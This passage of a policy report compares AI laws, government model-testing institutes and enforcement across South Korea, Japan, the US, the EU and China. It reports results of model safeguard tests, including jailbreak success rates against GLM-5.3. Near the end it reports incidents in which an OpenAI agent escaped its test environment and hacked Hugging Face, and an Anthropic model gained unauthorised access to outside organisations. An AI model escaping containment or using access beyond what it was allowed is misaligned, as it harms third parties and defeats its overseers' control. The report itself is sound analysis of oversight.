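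The ministry defends the delay by saying it gives companies time to prepare. It has published guidelines on each main duty and runs a help desk that answers companies' questions about their products.

### What changed in 2026?

The National Assembly passed its first amendments to the Act at the end of December 2025, before the Act took effect. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* records that they renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, widened its mandate and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. Some parts took effect on 22 January 2026 and the rest on 21 July, a week after the government approved a revised decree, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

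The changes that began in July are nearly all forms of support. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy goods and services. The state can help pay for AI services for "AI-vulnerable" people. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the draft decree included in this group disabled people, people over 65, job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. In October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026) reported a further amendment that requires those who build training data in government-funded projects to share it through AI Hub, a public platform.

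Proposals to tighten the rules have moved more slowly. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) surveys the nine amendment bills that lawmakers introduced between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety, which could cover dangerous models below the compute threshold. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. A third would extend the high-impact AI category from hiring to assigning work and managing staff. Others would relax the rules, for example by exempting simple photo edits from labelling. All nine were still at an early stage in August.

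In November the strategy committee decided that ministries should generally amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones. Defence and security, which the Basic Act does not cover, will get a separate law, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

### What can Japan's government do under the AI Promotion Act?

Japan's law has been in full force since 1 September 2025. The Cabinet Office's text of the Act has 28 articles in four chapters, covering general provisions, basic measures, the national AI plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters. It has no chapter on penalties. The prime minister leads the headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet, so AI policy gets more senior attention in Japan than in most countries.

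The Act's main provisions require the government to draw up a national plan, write guidelines that follow international norms, and study AI developments and cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights. They also allow it to respond to what it finds with guidance, advice and information. The government's power to name a company that behaves badly rests on this last, broadly worded provision.

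Japan's AI law requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with the government's measures, but it sets no penalty for refusing. If a developer declines to give officials its safety test results, they can ask again, advise it to comply, or make the refusal public. The law does not let them fine the developer, order it to hand over the results, or take its product off the market. It also contains no compute threshold and no list of high-risk uses.

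Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first national AI plan in December 2025. The plan aims to spread the use of AI, strengthen Japan's ability to develop it, make it more trustworthy, and adapt work and society to it. It is mainly a programme for ministries, and its safety proposals include a larger role for Japan's AI safety institute.

The AI Guidelines for Business, now in version 1.2, give companies more practical advice. The communications and industry ministries first published them in April 2024, before the Act existed. The guidelines divide companies into developers, which build AI; providers, which turn it into products and services; and business users. They set out ten common principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and explain how each kind of company should follow them. For instance, a provider should tell business users about a system's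 limits and proper uses, and the business users should keep to those uses. The guidelines also include checklists for applying the advice.

The guidelines' advice for developers of the most advanced systems also draws on the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct, which the G7 agreed under Japan's presidency in 2023. Under the code, developers should test systems before release, look for misuse afterwards and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. These recommendations resemble several of the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, but a company that disregards them in Japan breaks no AI law.

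### The same diagnostic product under both laws

A company would face substantial regulation in both South Korea and Japan before first selling software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays for a doctor to check, because both countries treat such software as a medical device.

In South Korea, the company needs clearance from the food and drug safety ministry, and the AI Basic Act adds its own duties. The software is almost certainly high-impact AI, because medical devices are a listed field and a missed tumour can kill. The company would therefore need the plans, human supervision and records described above. The Act accepts equivalent measures taken under other laws, so the company would not have to do everything twice. In Japan, the software generally needs the health minister's approval, after review by the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency. Anyone who sells a device without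 the required approval can go to prison for up to three years. Since 2020, manufacturers have also been able to get a plan for later improvements approved in advance, which suits software that its developer keeps retraining.

| Question | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Does medical-device law apply? | Yes | Yes |
| How does the AI law classify the product? | Almost certainly high-impact AI | It has no such categories |
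| What must the company do under the AI law? | Manage and explain risks, protect users, supervise, keep records | Cooperate with government measures |
| Whom must it tell about the AI? | Users, probably the hospital or doctor | Nobody under the AI law; the guidelines advise disclosure |
| What happens if it breaches the AI law? | Usually a corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won | Guidance and possibly publicity |

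The patient gains less from the Korean law than it might appear from the table. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, shows that the Act's notice and protection duties are owed to "users", and that the ministry interprets that term to include businesses that use AI made by others. A hospital would therefore probably be the user, and the patient would only be an affected person. Only the impact assessment concerns affected people, and it is optional.

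The two countries differ more in how they treat a tool that ranks job applicants. No Japanese agency has to approve it before sale, and the AI Promotion Act adds no specific duties. An applicant would depend for protection on employment and privacy law and on the company's willingness to follow the guidelines. In South Korea, the AI Basic Act lists hiring as a covered field, so the vendor would have to plan for the tool's risks and have people supervise it. The Act therefore adds the most where no older law already requires a check.

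### Why did the two countries choose differently?

South Korea and Japan both have industrial ambitions for AI, so ambition cannot explain why their laws differ. In its AI plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the Korean government aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Japan says it wants to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Both countries also depend heavily on frontier models from companies that they can neither license nor tax. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats this position as the defining problem of "AI middle powers".

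Domestic politics explains more of the difference. Park, a law professor in Seoul who also works with the presidential AI council, traces the Korean law partly to the ministry that promoted it. The ministry's AI division grew out of a telecommunications regulator that had gradually extended its authority from phone networks to internet companies. A single law for all industries gave it authority over a technology that other ministries also wanted to govern. Park calls this bureaucratic rent-seeking, an agency's pursuit of its own power at the public's expense. Park is not neutral, having advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU. Park also offers a more sympathetic explanation. When a shocking accident happens in South Korea and no law punishes those responsible, the press and public tend to blame the government.

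The ministry also needed votes. Civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, wanted an EU-style law that banned some uses of AI, and progressive lawmakers listened to them. An early bill included the principle that companies could release AI first and face regulation later. The National Human Rights Commission urged lawmakers in 2023 to delete it, and the bill expired when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. The next Assembly dropped the principle and merged nineteen bills into a law that offered subsidies to industry and safeguards to civic groups.

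South Korean lawmakers put speed ahead of precision. The chair of the committee that reviewed the final bill said it was right to go ahead "with the passenger doors open" and fix any defects later. Korean ministries often ask lawmakers to introduce bills for them, which avoids the regulatory impact assessment that a government bill needs. Even the law's term "high-impact AI" owed much to a Canadian bill that expired in January 2025 without becoming law.

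Japan's government drafted its own bill, building on years of voluntary rules. It had published principles for human-centred AI in 2019, led the G7's work on advanced AI in 2023 and issued the business guidelines in 2024. By 2025 it could present the Act as a way to organise this work rather than as a new system of control.

Japanese ministries also have a long tradition of administrative guidance, in which officials ask companies to do things they have no legal power to require. Companies usually agree, because the same ministry may decide on their next licence or subsidy and because their competitors will probably comply too. Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, following the guidance is voluntary and officials may not treat a company badly for refusing, but a company that expects to deal with a ministry for decades has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

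Japan's approach also relies on existing law. Medical-device law covers diagnostic software, privacy law covers personal data, copyright law covers copied articles and images, and the criminal code covers fraud. On this view, a general AI law would repeat these rules or conflict with them. South Korea has similar sector laws, and Park argues that its Basic Act overlaps with them.

*한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes the Korean Act as mixing the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry, with more weight on industry, so the contrast with Japan should not be exaggerated. South Korea also has large internet companies of its own to protect. Naver held 63% of the country's search market in 2025, and Google held 30%. American companies also lobbied for lighter duties, and Park reports that the government weighed their views carefully because of the US alliance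 and possible trade disputes.

### What do critics in South Korea want?

Companies complain mostly that they cannot tell what South Korea's AI law covers. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours innovation, criticises the law for definitions that cover ordinary tools and for judging firms by their paperwork instead of their systems' performance. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) found that industry still had questions about the criteria for high-impact AI six months after the law took effect.

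One dispute concerns AI that a company builds for its own use. Suppose a bank develops a system that decides who gets a loan. The bank provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it might argue that it is not an AI provider and need not tell applicants about the system. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, warned of this reading at a seminar in November and asked the government to rule it out. Shin & Kim, however, give a company that develops its own AI and offers loan screening as an example of a business the Act covers. An employer that built its own hiring tool could try the same argument as the bank.

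Kang also asked whether an AI system that sets insurance premiums or trades shares counts as high-impact, and how much weight an employee must give an AI score before the system that produced it counts as high-impact. The ministry's guidelines evidently have not settled these questions.

Civic groups think the law protects too few people. In a statement the day after it took effect, Minbyun and others said it neglected citizens' safety and human rights. Park raises a similar concern about people affected by AI, but opposes the EU-style law the groups wanted. Park adds that the ministry's interpretation makes developers protect banks and hospitals that often have more control over how a system operates than the developers do. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, told the November seminar that the Act doesn't adequately cover compensation or who is responsible when an AI agent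 causes damage, but also wanted lawmakers to assess the cost of any new rule before passing it.

The ministry has responded to companies with a principle of "minimum necessary regulation", set out when it presented the draft decree in September 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. It has given less to civic groups, which won the deletion of the "regulate later" principle but not the bans they asked for. The presidential council has accepted part of Park's criticism and told the ministry to amend the Act. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, promised in November that ministries would follow a common approach, so that companies could predict the rules and citizens could feel safe (Electronic Times, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*, 2026).

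### Can guidance work without penalties?

The Japanese approach has advantages. Ministries can revise guidelines without asking the legislature, and the guidelines have already reached version 1.2 while South Korea has been debating the meaning of "user". Guidelines can also describe good practice in detail without defining exactly which products count as AI. A company may speak more openly about a near miss to officials who cannot fine it.

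A $20,000 fine will not deter a large company, so South Korea's law also depends on companies' concern for their reputation and their wish to stay on good terms with the government. Japan gets much of the same effect without the legal disputes. Soft law is also common among countries in a similar position. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were binding.

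But guidance works best on companies that need the government's goodwill, such as Japanese banks and carmakers. A small developer of an app for making fake nude images doesn't need that goodwill, and publishing its name may even bring it customers. Foreign frontier developers are in between, since they want Japanese business but make their main decisions elsewhere. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI to avoid infringing the copyright of Japanese manga and anime with its video app, Sora 2. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control over their characters, so the episode is weak evidence that such requests work.

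Voluntary rules also leave the government with poor information. If no company has to report whether it follows the guidelines, officials cannot easily tell a successful rule from one that everybody ignores. South Korea has the same problem during its grace period, but it can solve it by allowing investigations to begin, while Japan would have to change its law.

Japanese companies had little reason to object to an Act that could not fine them. But guidance can still affect their liability, because a court deciding a negligence claim may consider whether the company followed it. Cautious firms may therefore treat every recommendation as compulsory while reckless competitors ignore the guidance.

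Other critics want firmer rules on particular harms. Japan's newspaper publishers have called for stronger legal protection against AI services that summarise their articles, and opponents of the Act argued that it did too little for people's rights. The government answers that existing laws already punish serious wrongs and that officials can investigate new ones as they appear. Three large newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, tested existing law in August 2025 by suing the American AI search company Perplexity for copyright infringement. Copyright law gives the newspapers a claim, but a person whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job may have no comparable claim and may never learn that an AI system made the decision.

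## Can these governments test advanced AI models themselves?

A government that can't test a model has to rely on what the model's developer reports. Of the five governments, the United States has the deepest access to frontier models and has published the most detailed results, although its testing centre is small and can't require developers to provide models. The EU can require this, but has little public record of testing. Japan's institute published its own test of a Chinese model in October 2026, and South Korea's institute has done less. China's official checks on chatbots mostly concern content.

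### What a government needs for a test

Access to a model is most valuable before release, while the developer can still add safeguards or delay the launch. To find out what the model can do, testers also need the developer to give them a non-public version with the filters switched off, because a public chatbot may refuse to write an attack program that the underlying model could write easily.

Testing advanced models requires specialists who can invent tasks that the model did not see in training and work out whether a failure was caused by the model or by a faulty set-up. AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. Testing AI agents also takes a lot of computing power. For one simulated attack on a company network, British and American testers gave a model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) each, which is up to a billion tokens for a single result.

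Secure facilities matter because a thief could copy a model from a careless tester, and because tests for weapons risks may draw on secret knowledge. An agent may also escape its test environment. In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for this danger. It advises organisations that train or evaluate agents to verify that containment works before restarting an agent, and to notify the government of incidents.

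Finally, a government needs a way to act on a bad result. The European Commission can order a provider to make changes and China's internet regulator can refuse a filing number, but American testers can only advise.

### The institutes compared

The table includes Britain's AI Security Institute for comparison. A dash means the table gives no figure, not necessarily that the government keeps it secret.

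| Body | Mandate | Staff and budget | Legal right of access to models | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Industry's contact point for testing; test methods | Staff –; $10 million a year | None; voluntary agreements | Six reports on Chinese models since September 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | Over 125 in the whole Office in 2025; safety unit –; budget – | Yes, backed by fines | None known |
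| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Test methods, guidance, evaluations | About 30 in late 2025, with plans to double; budget – | None | GLM-5.3, October 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Research and evaluation | About 30 planned for 2025; budget – | None of its own | A Kakao model, 2025, with a standards association |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents China abroad, advises the government | – | None | None of its own; some members test models |
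| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research | – | None known | Co-led a 2026 report on frontier risks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models, research | Staff –; about $80 million a year | None; voluntary agreements | Many, some jointly with the US |

**The United States.** The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent agency, NIST (2025), described CAISI as industry's main contact in government for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that the government would not regulate models, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre's mandate also includes guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which is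 an awkward task for a body whose test results should be neutral.

The US centre for AI safety has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. In October the administration planned to have three senior officials report to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

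The centre also isn't in charge of the most sensitive work. Under Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the Commerce Department is only consulted. Because the process is classified, outsiders can't see the threshold. The administration finished the related voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

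**The European Union.** Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. But the Act does not cover testing before release, so the Commission probably cannot compel access until a model is released. The Commission's AI Office has a safety unit, but the Office's staff also work on innovation, robotics and compliance. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors, for about €9 million, to help it assess the dangers covered by the Code of Practice. Hiring contractors is quicker than recruiting experts, but the Office still needs staff who can judge the quality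 of the contractors' tests.

**Japan and South Korea.** Japan set up its AI safety institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. The institute first wrote guides to evaluation and adversarial testing, and now tests models as well. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The AI Basic Act gives the South Korean institute a legal basis, but no right to demand a model. Developers of high-performance AI must send their risk results to the science ministry, but officials cannot verify the findings from those results alone.

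**China.** The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models. Several of its members test models themselves, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Their tests range from checking for content that could harm China's image to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The Beijing institute's researchers helped lead the World Internet Conference report by Qiao and colleagues, which found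 technical evaluation weak in most of the 24 countries it covered.

China's one advantage is that it alone has routine, compulsory access to public chatbots before release, through its filing procedure.

### What did the American tests of Chinese models find?

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what a small public body can do. Z.ai, a Beijing company, published the model's weights on 16 June 2026. The centre downloaded them and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the model during the test. To check its set-up, the centre first reproduced some of Z.ai's reported results. It then compared GLM-5.2 with leading American models, whose developers had provided versions without the usual outer filters.

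| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive: solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
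| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The models score almost the same in the last two rows because all four answer nearly everything correctly. The hacking and programming tests show a large gap. PortBench is especially informative because the centre wrote it and has never published it, so no developer can have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. A government without its own tests would have had only Z.ai's estimate.

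The centre also combined the results into a single scale, using a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

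In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. The biology test did not check whether the answers were right, so it does not show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can also remove its refusals altogether.

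A week after the centre published this report, it and Britain's institute released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way in, so the result applies to small, poorly defended networks.

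Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not achieve full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on this test, while the earlier report gave it 21.4%. Differences of two or three points between models therefore mean little, even when the same centre tests both.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap. The American centre published an assessment on 17 September, about a month after the model's release, and found it more capable at cyber attacks than other open models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a rival model, so an official test is a valuable check on their findings. Japan's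 institute provided another official test on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). All three tests came after release, when nobody could take the weights back, but hospitals and banks could still learn from them to expect better-equipped attackers.

### Why are there no recent reports on American models?

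The American centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre published the GLM-5.3 assessment in September and the incident practices in October. In late November it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide open for comment until February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using AI, for example in a laboratory task, compared with someone who has only ordinary tools.

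NIST's list of the centre's work shows no report devoted to an American model since a joint test with Britain under the Biden administration. Every later report on a particular model concerns a Chinese one, with American models included only for comparison. Confidentiality is a likely reason, since developers that share unreleased models want to protect their secrets. Politics may be another. When the centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". Even if the scores are accurate, a centre that publishes unfavourable results only about foreign models will have trouble persuading people abroad that it is neutral. Americans also learn little from its reports about the models they use most.

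The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept the results of advanced AI without evidence that others can verify. Governments could provide much of this evidence without revealing trade secrets. They could publish what they tested, how the model scored and what the developer changed as a result, while leaving out details that would help an attacker.

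### The international network and China's absence

The United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea belong to a network of public testing bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Kenya and Singapore. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The new name fits the network's work, and governments can agree on how to measure a model even when they disagree about regulation.

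The network's members have run several joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same results. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1. A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested two models in ten languages, since safeguards that work in English may fail in Korean or Swahili. A third covered AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyber attacks and tendency to leak private information. These exercises mostly used openly available models, and did more to improve testing methods than to show what the most advanced models can do. The network has since published a list of good practices and unsolved problems in measurement. It can't require developers to do anything. Small institutes gain the most from it because they can borrow tests they lack the resources to build.

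China is not a member. Outsiders can still test its open models, as the GLM reports show, but this depends heavily on companies publishing their weights. The British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be published. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. If Chinese developers kept their best models closed, foreign governments would know much less about them. They already know almost nothing about models that Chinese companies use only internally.

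The absence also hurts China. Its institutes miss the joint exercises and have no regular channel for comparing results with the Americans. If American and Chinese testers reached opposite conclusions about a dangerous model, neither side would have much reason to believe the other. Qiao and colleagues call for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the results, which suggests some Chinese interest in working more closely with other countries. The China AI Safety and Development Association was set up for such contacts. Membership would still be hard to arrange while American officials describe Chinese models as "adversary AI".

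### Does voluntary access make testers dependent on developers?

A company that volunteers its model can also decide when to hand it over, which version to provide and how long testers may keep it. It can stop cooperating after an embarrassing result, which the testers know when they write their report. The bargaining over the June order shows the companies' influence. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted to cut this to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order set the period at 30 days, but that period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release.

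Thirty days of access is enough for a set of established tests. The centre's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and its first findings on Kimi K3 took a week but covered much less. Thirty days is probably too short for a new study of biological uplift, which requires researchers to recruit volunteers and watch them work in a laboratory.

Defenders of voluntary access reply that testers get more through cooperation than they would through a legal order. The American centre's reports support them. Anthropic and OpenAI let it use versions of their models with the outer filters switched off. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was not on general sale. Moonshot had no such arrangement, and the testers had to work around its hosting. A cooperating developer's engineers can also explain how to get the best performance from a model, while a company complying under protest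 might provide only a login. Britain's institute has no legal right of access either, but its greater funding has made it one of the most capable testers in the world.

This argument supports keeping the relationship friendly, but it is a weak reason not to have a legal power in reserve. Bank supervisors talk to banks informally every week, and the banks are more forthcoming because the supervisors could order them to hand over their records. Most frontier developers already cooperate with the American government, so a legal duty to cooperate would be a small burden on them. The duty would matter if a company refused, or stopped cooperating when a competitor was about to release a stronger model.

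The EU is best placed to combine developers' cooperation with legal power, because signatories of its Code already report to the AI Office and the Commission can compel access if their reports are not enough. But it would need access to models before release, when its legal power probably doesn't apply, and enough experts to test them well. The United States has the cooperation and much of the expertise but lacks the legal power, which Congress could supply by passing one of the frontier AI bills now before it. The United States could also bring its testing budget closer to Britain's without any new regulatory power.

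## Are the rules enforced?

All five governments have acted against AI companies, but mostly under privacy, consumer, copyright and internet-content law. The newer AI laws have produced few penalties so far. Enforcement can be measured by whether a government has appointed the authorities it needs, whether they investigate, whether they issue penalties or orders, and whether companies change their conduct. A government can do well on one measure and badly on another. Spain did well on the first by setting up an AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU's AI Act became law.

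The table gives the main evidence up to early December 2026.

| Economy | Authorities | Investigations | Penalties or orders | Company conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office at work; 9 of 27 states had named both required authorities by June | Formal questions to AI developers since August | None from the Commission under the AI Act; several privacy fines | Over 180 signatories to a labelling code; many weak training-data summaries |
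| United States | FTC and state attorneys general; no AI regulator | FTC inquiry into companion chatbots | FTC orders, one later withdrawn; state settlements | Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors |
| China | CAC and its local offices | Cleanup campaigns and local checks | Thousands of AI products removed or corrected; court damages | Large platforms label AI content |
| South Korea | Science ministry and privacy commission | Privacy inspections | Privacy fines and recommendations; AI-law fines mostly on hold | DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to another company |
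| Japan | AI Strategy Headquarters and privacy commission | Inquiries to companies | Guidance and warnings | X restricted Grok, under pressure from several countries |

### Have EU countries appointed their authorities?

Each EU member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that assess some AI systems. Most missed the deadline. By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both, twelve had named one or had plans pending, and six had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the EU AI Act. Germany and France were among the twelve, each with a bill still to pass. Austria and Belgium had named neither.

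Other counts differ. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight countries in March. In April, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of those eight as provisional. It left Denmark, Finland and Hungary blank, although they had already appointed authorities under national law. The list therefore understated progress in some countries and overstated it in others.

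Counting authorities is even less reliable. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a total almost fifty times as high, apparently because it includes many existing regulators of particular products and industries. About two thirds of the countries Cabas Arráiz mapped divide the work among existing regulators, whose inspectors already know banks or medical devices but may know little about AI.

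These counts don't show whether the authorities have enough money. The Act requires adequate funding, staff and infrastructure, but a country can name an existing telecoms regulator without giving it any new employees. The legal position can also be unclear. Denmark designated three authorities in a 2025 law, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish news report, reported in August that the country still had no national supervisor or complaint route. This may be because the 2025 law did not cover the transparency duties that began that month.

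The European Commission can take a member state to court for failing to appoint authorities, but such cases are slow. In the meantime, a company in a country without an authority has the same duties as its competitors elsewhere but faces much less risk of enforcement.

### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

The Commission's AI Office has moved faster. It opened channels for complaints from the public and for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes another, for companies that build products on someone else's model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes the Office's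 approach before August as very cooperative.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the most detail on these requests. The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer a formal request may get a second one and then a fine.

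The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI agents. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office acted because it considered the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). By 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and formal probes could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

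The Commission had asked many questions but had not fined a model provider under the Act. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a hasty fine could fail in court. But a Commission spokesman's claim to reporters in September that the Act was "fully enforced", quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), was premature.

The incidents may also be a poor first case for the Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. OpenAI could argue that the law did not yet apply. The Commission could reply that the exemption protects experiments inside a laboratory, not attacks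 on other companies, or that a provider with models already on the market must have adequate security throughout. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, the EU would have little power over accidents involving the newest and least understood models.

Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In an open letter to EU leaders, the Future Society and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for more capacity to check those declarations.

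Evidence on companies' conduct is mixed. Yicai reported in August that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed the voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. Signing does not show that they follow it. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. Some of the missing summaries may not be required yet, because the deadline for older models is August 2027.

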